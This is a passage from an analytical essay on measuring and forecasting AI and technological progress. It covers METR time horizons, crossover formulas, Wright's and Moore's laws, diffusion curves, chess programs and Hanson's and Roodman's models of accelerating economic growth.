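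Pooling also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than the index predicted and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed signs of the opposite pattern. More seriously, the index leaves out whatever separates passing tests from doing a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, which included the two models at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

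Anyone who uses an index to calculate growth should also check whether its publisher has changed the scale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, needed a consistent measure of quality for hundreds of models. They could not use a leading commercial index as it stood, because its publisher rescales it whenever the tests inside it change, so they built their own from the individual test results.

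### What the time horizon measures

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to make test results understandable to non-specialists. It hires skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts at each task. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

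The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Doing many short jobs does not lengthen a system's horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

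METR's human times are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project, because the tasks come with full instructions and need no knowledge of a company or its existing code. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and the horizon can be very different in other fields. METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking, and put one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

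Hours have a true zero, so it is correct to say that a horizon has doubled. It does not follow that the system is twice as capable, just as a translator who can handle a 400-page book is not a hundred times as good as one who can manage a four-page letter. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) equates longer horizons with proportionally greater capability when it converts a seven-month doubling time into AI systems that become "over three times more capable each year" and over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

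Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A period of rapid doubling might mean that AI research sped up, or that the systems' horizons were moving through the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

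Doubling the horizon does not double the work a company can hand over. METR points out that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that the failures of better systems tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Measuring a horizon at 99% would require about 300 varied and nearly error-free tasks at every length, and nobody has such a set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from his method, since he estimated the benchmark horizons from a pooled index rather than direct tests. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and his method probably doesn't account for all of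 it.

METR needs long tasks to measure long time horizons, and its supply is limited. With the set it was using in the spring of 2026, METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and estimates well below that were already very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR added much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems now manage about a working week. The update also included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

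Despite these faults, the time horizon measures rates better than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a consistent error in the human timings could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected on a scale with a true zero, because an error that multiplies every value by the same factor cancels out when one value is divided by another. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out, and the reanalysis could not rule one out because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

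### The cost of a result and the share of work

Another approach is to hold the result constant and measure how long it takes to reach. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers tried to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measure is in hours, which anyone can understand and an employer can price. The estimate comes from one task in a pilot study, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

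Market prices are another way to measure cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, so the same money buys a little over three times as much a year later. Their prices come from a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text, so large companies with long contracts may not see the same fall.

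A cost measure has no earlier cost to compare against when a result is new. Penicillin had no price in 1900, so no price index could show the full gain from discovering it. A cost measure is also a poor guide once AI does its part of a job almost for free, because the remaining cost comes from deciding what to ask for, checking the answer or waiting for an experiment, and further progress in AI hardly changes the total.

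The share of work automated is the closest of the five to what most people want to know, but it depends on how one counts. If AI takes over half the tasks in every job, the share of jobs fully automated is zero. If it takes over every task in half the jobs, the share is 50%, although machines might have taken on the same number of hours in both cases. The list of jobs also changes over time. Machines now do most of what American workers did in 1800, when the majority farmed, yet most adults still have jobs because people moved to work that wasn't on the 1800 list. A forecaster has to decide whether to keep the old list or update it, and the choice can greatly change the answer.

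### Hanson and Shapira on what to watch

In a 2024 debate, Hanson and Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI, found that much of their disagreement came from using different measures. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. He extrapolated from the slow rise in that share and thought it quite possible that people would still do some jobs better than machines in 2100. Shapira tracks what he calls optimisation power, which is how many kinds of problem AI can tackle and how well it tackles each. By that measure, self-driving cars had made great progress because they could handle more and more road situations, even though they had put few drivers out of work.

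Hanson argues for measuring automation directly because it is what he cares about, and he is unlikely to miss it if he tracks it. He would follow something else only if someone gave him a theory of why it mattered. He added that past accelerations in growth were visible while they were happening, and that he expects the next to take about five years, which would leave time to respond.

Shapira replied that if tigers had been able to follow economic statistics, they would have seen human growth speed up in the late 1700s. But by then it was much too late for them, because tigers adapt through their genes, over hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson answered that animals, unlike people, had no institutions to watch for threats and coordinate a response. He also conceded that an observer can look at the wrong level of detail. Someone who tracked mammals as a group a million years ago would have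 missed the humans among them.

That concession matters more than Hanson allowed. AI systems that did most of the research inside one company could be extremely powerful while barely changing national employment. Laws and habits can also delay adoption for years after a machine is good enough, so Hanson's measure, the share of jobs, is a late indicator of ability. Its dependence on adoption is also a strength, because an impressive demonstration doesn't affect the measure unless it leads to a useful product.

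Shapira's measure would detect the new ability sooner, but it has no units. Nobody can say whether optimisation power doubled last year, because the answer depends on how we divide the world into problems and weight them. Driving could count as one problem or as thousands. The measure also ignores cost and whether anyone wants the result, so it would have recorded the Kodak engineers' progress but not shown when people would buy a digital camera. It can give us a reason to look more closely, while Hanson's can support an estimate of a growth rate.

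### Matching the measure to the decision

The best guide to choosing a measure is the decision it will inform. A hospital considering a system to read scans needs to know how many tumours the system misses per thousand patients and what each scan costs. The system's place on a pooled index will not help. A government planning retraining programmes should track the share of hours or wages, using a list of tasks that it updates. To judge when a system becomes dangerous, the same government needs success rates on specific dangerous tasks, measured before release, because employment figures would come too late.

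Results on any measure are worth reporting on two scales, usually the raw numbers and their logarithms. Suppose a newcomer went from 10 to 20 over the past year and the established system stays at 80. If the newcomer keeps adding 10 a year, it will draw level in six years, and if it keeps doubling, in two. The choice of scale affects only the forecast, because the actual crossover will happen on the same day on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. If a decision would be the same for two years as for six, the choice of scale does not matter. Otherwise, the decision-maker needs evidence about whether the yearly gain or the growth rate has held steady in the past.

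## Comparing growth rates and estimating the crossover

If both systems keep growing at steady rates, four numbers are enough to date the crossover: today's two levels and the two growth rates. After t years, each system has multiplied its level by its own growth factor t times, and at the crossover the results are equal:

new level × (1 + new rate)^t = old level × (1 + old rate)^t

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

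t = ln(old level / new level) / (ln(1 + new rate) − ln(1 + old rate))

The numerator is the size of the gap, and the denominator is how fast it closes. For a newcomer at 1% of the established system's level, the numerator is ln 100, or about 4.6.

| Newcomer's growth | Established system's growth | Years to crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 3% a year | 15 |
| 20% a year | 3% a year | 30 |
| 10% a year | 3% a year | 70 |
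| 40% a year | 10% a year | 19 |
| 20% a year | 10% a year | 53 |

The size of the starting gap affects the crossover date less than the growth rates do. A newcomer growing at 40% a year against the old system's 3% catches up in 15 years if it starts at 1% of the old level, and in 22.5 years if it starts at 0.1%. Starting ten times further behind adds 7.5 years, while halving the newcomer's growth rate adds 15. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it on estimating the rates. When the two rates are close, a small error in either can move the crossover by decades. If the newcomer grows more slowly than the old system, the formula gives a negative number, which means the gap is widening.

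### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters usually estimate a growth rate by plotting the logarithm of cost or performance against the date and measuring the slope. This assumes a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so progress depends on how much people have made rather than on the date.

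In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted each formula only to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

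Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year, and cost data alone can't show which law applies. Their predictions differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. If each doubling started to take four years, Wright's law would predict a fall of 5.4% a year, while Moore's would still predict 10.6%.

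A government can bring a crossover forward by buying more of the new technology if Wright's law holds, but can only wait if Moore's law does. War production is one of the few good tests of the two laws, because armies order more for reasons unrelated to cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs.

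Forecasters can't use one law to check the other, however. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when Moore's law forecasts too high a cost, Wright's law usually does too, and by a similar amount.

### How wrong the forecasts are

Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows by about 2.5% a year, but a ten-year forecast can be off by much more than 25%, as their solar power forecast shows. From data ending in 2009, they expected electricity from household solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. When they made the forecast, coal power cost about 5 cents, so the 2030 range ran from less than a tenth of that price to more than double it. These ranges show only the typical error, so a result outside them would not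 be very surprising.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow. They treat the logarithm of a price as a random walk with a trend. Each year's price starts from last year's, moves by the average trend, and then receives a random shock that never washes out. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to

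τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and the second from not knowing the true trend. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on 33 yearly changes, the terms are 20 and about 12. With only five changes they are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend. A forecaster with a short record should worry much more about the slope than about future surprises.

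Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, using six years of prices to predict up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year has typical yearly shocks of about 10%, and one whose cost falls by 50% a year has shocks of about 40%.

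They applied the method to an example in which solar panels cost three times as much as a rival whose price has no trend, and solar prices fall by 10% a year. The best estimate of the time until solar becomes cheaper is ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years. If the rival's price stays constant, their full formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20. The 11-year estimate is therefore the middle of a very wide distribution, even with 33 years of data.

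The real uncertainty is probably wider still. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, whose costs rose by roughly 13% a year in their data, although experts had forecast much lower costs for decades. An analyst in 1960 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. The published errors come only from technologies that improved, so someone judging a new one also has to allow for the chance that it won't.

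### How fast technologies usually improve

A claim that a new technology improves by 40% a year should be compared with the rates for other technologies. Singh and colleagues sorted almost all US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each was improving. The mean was 19% a year. More than 60% of the technologies improved by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. The rates ranged from 1.9% for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for network management software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the extremes in the final version of the research as 2% and 216%.

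These rates are the exponent k in the growth formula e^(kt), so 228.8% means nearly a tenfold improvement every year. The rate for chips under Moore's law is 36.5%, and only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improve faster. The 40% newcomer in the crossover table has a k of about 34%, close to the rate for chips. A newcomer with a k of 12.5% would need 48 years to close a hundredfold gap with a system growing by 3% a year, and most technologies have a lower k than that.

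The 3% rate for the established system is also doubtful. Only 134 of the technologies improved by less than 5% a year, so 3% is unusually slow. A forecaster who assumes such a low rate without measuring it will usually predict the crossover too early.

But Singh and colleagues estimated most of these rates from patents, and had measured improvement for only 30 technologies. They found that technologies improve faster when their patents are more central in the network of patent citations, and used that relationship to estimate the other rates. The approach is reasonable for ranking technologies. It is least reliable for software, which has all of the 20 fastest rates, and they acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods.

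Singh told MIT News, "Technologies that improve faster win the market." Under the crossover formula, a new technology that improves faster will eventually overtake the old one if both rates hold. But the old technology may speed up, and the new one may be better for years before many people can use it.

### The sailing ship effect

Sailing ships improved a great deal during the nineteenth century, while they competed with steamships for about sixty years. Writers on technology have often explained this as a reaction to steam and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. *The "sailing-ship effect" as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines the effect as improvements that people deliberately seek in an old technology because a rival is emerging.

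Researchers disagree about whether competition from steam led to improvements in sailing ships, the history that gave the "sailing-ship effect" its name. Mendonça (2013), in *The "sailing ship effect"*, reviewed the maritime record and found that merchant sailing ships modernised before steam became an effective competitor, so steam cannot have been the cause. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, ran a new statistical analysis and concluded that the effect did occur. *Leader follower dynamics in real historical time* also finds that steam and sail influenced each other later in the nineteenth century.

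Part of the difficulty is that steam threatened sailing ships at different times on different routes. Steamships needed coal, so they took over short routes long before they could carry cheap cargo halfway round the world. Statistics on ships' performance also can't show what shipbuilders intended, since growing trade and cheaper iron would have given them reasons to build better sailing ships even without the steam engine.

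A forecaster should estimate how much a response would matter, which doesn't require settling the dispute. If the established system responds by raising its growth from 3% to 10% a year, a newcomer growing by 40% a year overtakes it after 19 years instead of 15. For a newcomer growing by 20% a year, the same response moves the crossover from 30 years to 53, which may be beyond anybody's planning horizon.

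How long the response lasts matters too. If the old system grows by 10% a year for only five years and then returns to 3%, the crossover with a newcomer growing by 40% a year is delayed by just over a year. Most old technologies near their limits could grow faster only briefly.

### Waiting for supporting technologies

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Machines that print finer patterns can fit more circuits on a chip. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied all ten new generations of these machines sold between 1972 and 2009. When first sold, each generation could print finer features than the machines then leading the market, so on this measure the crossover had already happened by launch.

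The time each generation took to outsell the previous one varied greatly. Adner and Kapoor attribute the differences to whether the new machine needed new masks and chemicals and whether the old machine could still be improved.

| New masks and chemicals needed | Room for the old machine to improve | Cases | Time to outsell the old machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | 4 | 3 years on average |
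| Few | Much | 1 | 7 years |
| Many | Much | 3 | More than 11 years on average, counting one that had still not done so |
| Many | Little | 2 | Never |

One of the slow cases was a machine that used ultraviolet light of a shorter wavelength than before. It went on sale in 1988 and took eleven years to become the market leader. The existing coatings did not react properly to the new light, and chemists needed years to develop one that did. Meanwhile, better masks allowed the older machines to print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500, so the new machine had to beat a higher standard than at launch.

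Another of the slow cases, a machine using light of a still shorter wavelength, had almost no sales by the time Adner and Kapoor wrote. Two earlier machines, one using electron beams and the other X-rays, also failed to displace their old rival, although it had little room to improve. While they still lacked suitable masks and coatings, another new machine arrived that could use the existing ones, and it took the market. Someone who predicted in 1978 that the old machine would soon lose its lead would have been right, but could easily have picked the wrong successor.

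Adner and Kapoor distinguish how well a technology performs in its makers' hands from how well it performs in use. An electric car may be excellent, but its owner also needs somewhere to charge it. The crossover formula should be based on performance in use, which can stay flat for years while the product itself improves.

Their evidence is better for explaining past transitions than for forecasting new ones. It consists of ten cases from one industry, and they judged an old machine's room for improvement by how much it later improved, which nobody could have known at the time. The need for new masks and chemicals was easier to see in advance, because engineers were already writing about it in trade journals.

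### From better performance to replacement

Once a newcomer starts winning customers, its market share gives the forecaster something new to measure. In 1971 J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry, two researchers at General Electric, proposed a simple formula for how a new product takes over from an old one. If f is the newcomer's share of the market, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(b(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the date at which the newcomer reaches half the market and b is how fast the takeover runs. The left-hand side is the ratio of new sales to old, which grows exponentially, while the share itself follows an S-curve.

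Suppose a newcomer's share rises from 1% to 5% in five years. The ratio of new sales to old rises from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of 5.2, so b is ln 5.2 / 5, or about 0.33 a year. To reach half the market, the ratio must rise from 1/19 to 1, which takes ln 19 / 0.33, or about nine more years. Going from half to 90% takes almost another seven. These estimates are sensitive to small errors in the early shares, which are hard to measure. If the true share after five years were 4%, the newcomer would need eleven more years to reach half the market instead of nine.

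The formula assumes that the two products compete for a fixed set of uses and that the takeover, once begun, runs to completion. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) objects that technologies interact in many other ways. For example, the spread of American railways at first increased the number of horses, because trains carried more goods to stations and horses had to take them the rest of the way (Roots of Progress, 2024). Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, and the tractors that finally replaced the horses used a different kind of engine.

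Electric motors replaced steam in factories slowly. Warren Devine, an economic historian, estimated in 1983 that motors supplied about 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Fisher and Pry's formula, fitted to the first two figures, gives a reasonably good forecast of about 84% for 1929. The formula would not have helped in the 1880s, because motors did not yet have a measurable share.

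The delay came mainly from the need to redesign factories and had little to do with the quality of the motors. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central shaft through belts. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) notes that electric drive wasted less energy than belts in all but the simplest layouts, so a factory could gain just by replacing the belts. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order the work required, but this meant redesigning the whole factory. Roots of Progress estimates that it took about fifty years from the first motors to transform factory production. A forecaster could have correctly judged that motors were better than steam engines and still expected the productivity gains decades too soon.

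### Chess programs against the best players

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were about thirty years too early. They had no growth rate to work from because no program had yet earned a tournament rating. Forecasters could do much better by the late 1980s.

Chess suits the crossover formula because people and programs can play each other and earn ratings in the same way. Elo points are already logarithms of the odds of winning, so the formula only requires dividing the gap in points by the number of points it shrinks each year.

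| | 1983 | 1989 | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program | 2,250 (Belle) | 2,551 (Deep Thought) | 50 |
| Best human | 2,710 (Anatoly Karpov) | 2,775 (Garry Kasparov) | 11 |
| Gap | 460 | 224 | Closing by 39 |

In 1989 the gap was 224 rating points and was closing by 39 points a year, so a straight-line forecast put the crossover a little under six years away, in about 1995. Ignoring the improvement of the best humans would have given 1993. However, the programs had American ratings and the champions had international ones, and American ratings tended to run 50 to 100 points higher for players of the same strength. Correcting for that widens the gap and moves the forecast to 1996 or 1997.

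In February 1996 Kasparov beat Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, by 4 points to 2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him by 3½ to 2½. The forecast was very accurate, but partly by luck. Deep Thought's rating came from only 25 games, so it could easily have been 60 points too high or too low, and that error alone would shift the predicted date by a year and a half. The actual crossover date is uncertain too. On the Elo formula, Deep Blue's scores put it about 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and about 60 above him in 1997, but six games are too few to estimate a rating to within much less than 100 points. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost in 1997, he would have won the match, and the accepted crossover date would be later.

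The forecast also depended on somebody paying to keep the trend going. IBM built the supercomputer Deep Blue to play chess, gave it 480 specialized chips, and dismantled it after the match. Programs running on more ordinary computers took longer to beat a world champion. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006. The crossover therefore came in 1997 for a purpose-built supercomputer, and by 2006 at the latest for a computer that a keen amateur could own.

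The gap has widened since. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, only 87 points above Kasparov's rating at the start of 1997. The best programs are now several hundred points stronger than any person. They also do the analysis of games that grandmasters used to do for one another. But spectators still want to watch people play, and programs still hold none of the places in the world championship.

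## Using the history of economic growth as a guide

A crossover estimate assumes that growth rates hold steady, but few technologies have a long enough record to show how often those rates change. The world economy has a very long record, and its growth has sped up greatly. *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists estimates that world output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, while the doubling that ended in 1975 took only 15. Some writers see a few jumps in this record, and others see a single curve that steadily steepens. Which interpretation we use affects how likely another speed-up seems and how much warning we would expect.

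### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson describes economic history as a series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he drafted in 1998 and revised in 2000, starts from the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output. De Long estimated ancient output mainly from ancient population, which is reasonable because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so output rose mainly when population did. Hanson replaced the figures from before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

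He fitted two formulas to them. One is the sum of four exponential curves. The other, which he prefers, combines three and lets each take over from the last either abruptly or gradually. Both come within 2% of the data on average, while the best simple accelerating curve misses by 10%. But each of his formulas has eight adjustable numbers, and a simple accelerating curve has only two or three, so he was bound to get a closer fit.

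| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | About 16 doublings of the largest brain |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | Output up about 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | Output up about 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | Output up at least 590 times |

Each mode grew roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. The late date for industry comes from the way the preferred formula handles transitions. If x and y are the outputs that the old and new modes would produce alone, then

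total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The economy switches to the faster mode almost at once when a is large, and very gradually when a is close to zero. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. He suggests that farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

In this formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, so we can calculate how long each transition takes. Farming's weight rose from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, less than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's weight takes only about 430 years to make the same rise, from the early 1800s to the 2230s, but that is nearly 70 of industry's doubling times.

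### Extrapolating to another mode

Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. If growth speeds up by the same factor as in one of those transitions, his preferred formula gives the next mode a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The sum of four curves gives a range from under three weeks to four years, because it splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller steps. His June 1998 summary, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. The history had barely changed, so the choice of formula can change the forecast by a factor of 100.

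Two speed-ups are a very small sample, and Hanson enlarged it by adding a growth mode from before humans existed. He used the size of the largest animal brains because an economy could not begin until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. But the sperm whale has the largest brain today and no economy, and the measure changes midway from brain size to the value of goods. Hanson concedes that the two are not directly comparable.

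Dropping brain size hardly changes the forecast of speed, since the other two speed-ups give doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, but it matters more for the date. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. On that count, only the 16 doublings of brain size give a future date, 2072. Hanson's other way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075 without using brain size, but there is little reason in the historical record to prefer either count.

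Hanson also checked what his formulas would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it dated the industrial transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. But it got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, and he concludes that his method estimates growth rates better than dates.

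### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration without separate modes. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, and those people went on to invent more. Kremer's simplest model therefore makes the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

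(dP/dt) / P = cP

where P is population and c is a constant. This is singular growth.

Kremer tested the formula on population estimates going back to 1 million BC, and found that each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. For the year 1, when there were about 170 million people, the formula gives growth of 0.09% a year, compared with 0.06% in his data. For 1960, when there were 3 billion, it gives 1.6%, compared with 2% in his data.

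Rising seas at the end of the last ice age provided a separate test by cutting the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the technology of the four surviving regions would match their order of size by luck. The match is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

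The simple formula fails for recent decades. With the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it predicts population growth of 4% a year, but the actual rate was about 1%. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model, in which technology eventually improves faster than population can respond, incomes rise, and richer people have fewer children. Economic growth then no longer produces more inventors as it used to. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that this could change if machines can substitute for human labour, because an economy can build machines much faster than families can raise children.

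### Roodman's forecast and his cautions

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gave the accelerating curve a more careful statistical form for the funder Open Philanthropy. He used world output since 10,000 BC instead of population, and allowed for events such as the Black Death by adding random shocks whose effects carry forward. In simplified form, the model in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

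growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is a steady loss or gain from other causes. The exponent B is how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, growth that gets going is singular. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In half of his simulations from 2019 onwards, output becomes infinite by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

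Errors in the oldest data change the forecast surprisingly little. When Roodman multiplied or divided the earliest figures by 2.7, with smaller adjustments to later ones, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Recent data matter much more. With the same series cut off at 2000, the median date was 2031, so adding 19 more years of data moved it back 16 years, to 2047.

Roodman also tested how well the formula predicted each period from earlier data alone. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations, and since 1990 it has been unusually low compared with them. If the formula were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. He takes the run of high results as a strong sign that the industrial revolution broke with the past, which is closer to Hanson's view than to the idea of a smooth curve.

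He does not expect infinite output, because the formula ignores the time that inventions take to spread, people's responses to change, and the limits of energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that economic growth may be much less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that either a boom or a collapse could follow. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a boom, if there is one.

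He still takes the curve seriously because theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Suppose that labour, machines, skills and technology each start at 1 and produce an output of 1. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and people use them twice as well. If investment then rises with output, adding 4 to each instead of 1, each reaches 6 and output grows ninefold to 36. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in standard economic models because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

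### What the two readings predict

| | Separate modes (Hanson) | One accelerating curve (Kremer, Roodman) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between revolutions | Roughly steady | Rises as population or output rises |
| Cause of the next speed-up | A way of growing that a smaller economy could not support | More people, or machines, producing ideas |
| How it would look | A jump to a rate 100 or more times as high | Doubling times that shorten step by step |
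| Where the mathematics leads | Another steady rate | Infinity at a finite date |

The farming era is the best period for comparing the two accounts, and Kremer's own population table fits Hanson's better there. The world's population was about 7 million in 4000 BC and was growing by 0.07% a year. By the year 1 it was 24 times as large but growing slightly more slowly. Kremer replies that wars and plagues obscure the pattern over shorter periods, and that growth averaged 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.07% from then until 1600. But almost all of that later rise came after 800.

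The two readings also imply different amounts of warning. Christiano, who expects the acceleration to resume, describes a future in which output doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two. A government would have more than a decade to notice the change. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

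*A note on historical economic growth*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, points out that both readings leave room for another speed-up. Karnofsky thinks the case for one would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate modes, since there is no strong reason for a series of modes to follow a pattern.

Some economists doubt that growth is exponential even within the industrial era. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, the output people get from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If so, percentage growth declines between these increases, so the slow growth of recent decades would be normal and would not rule out another increase.

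### Poor data and few transitions

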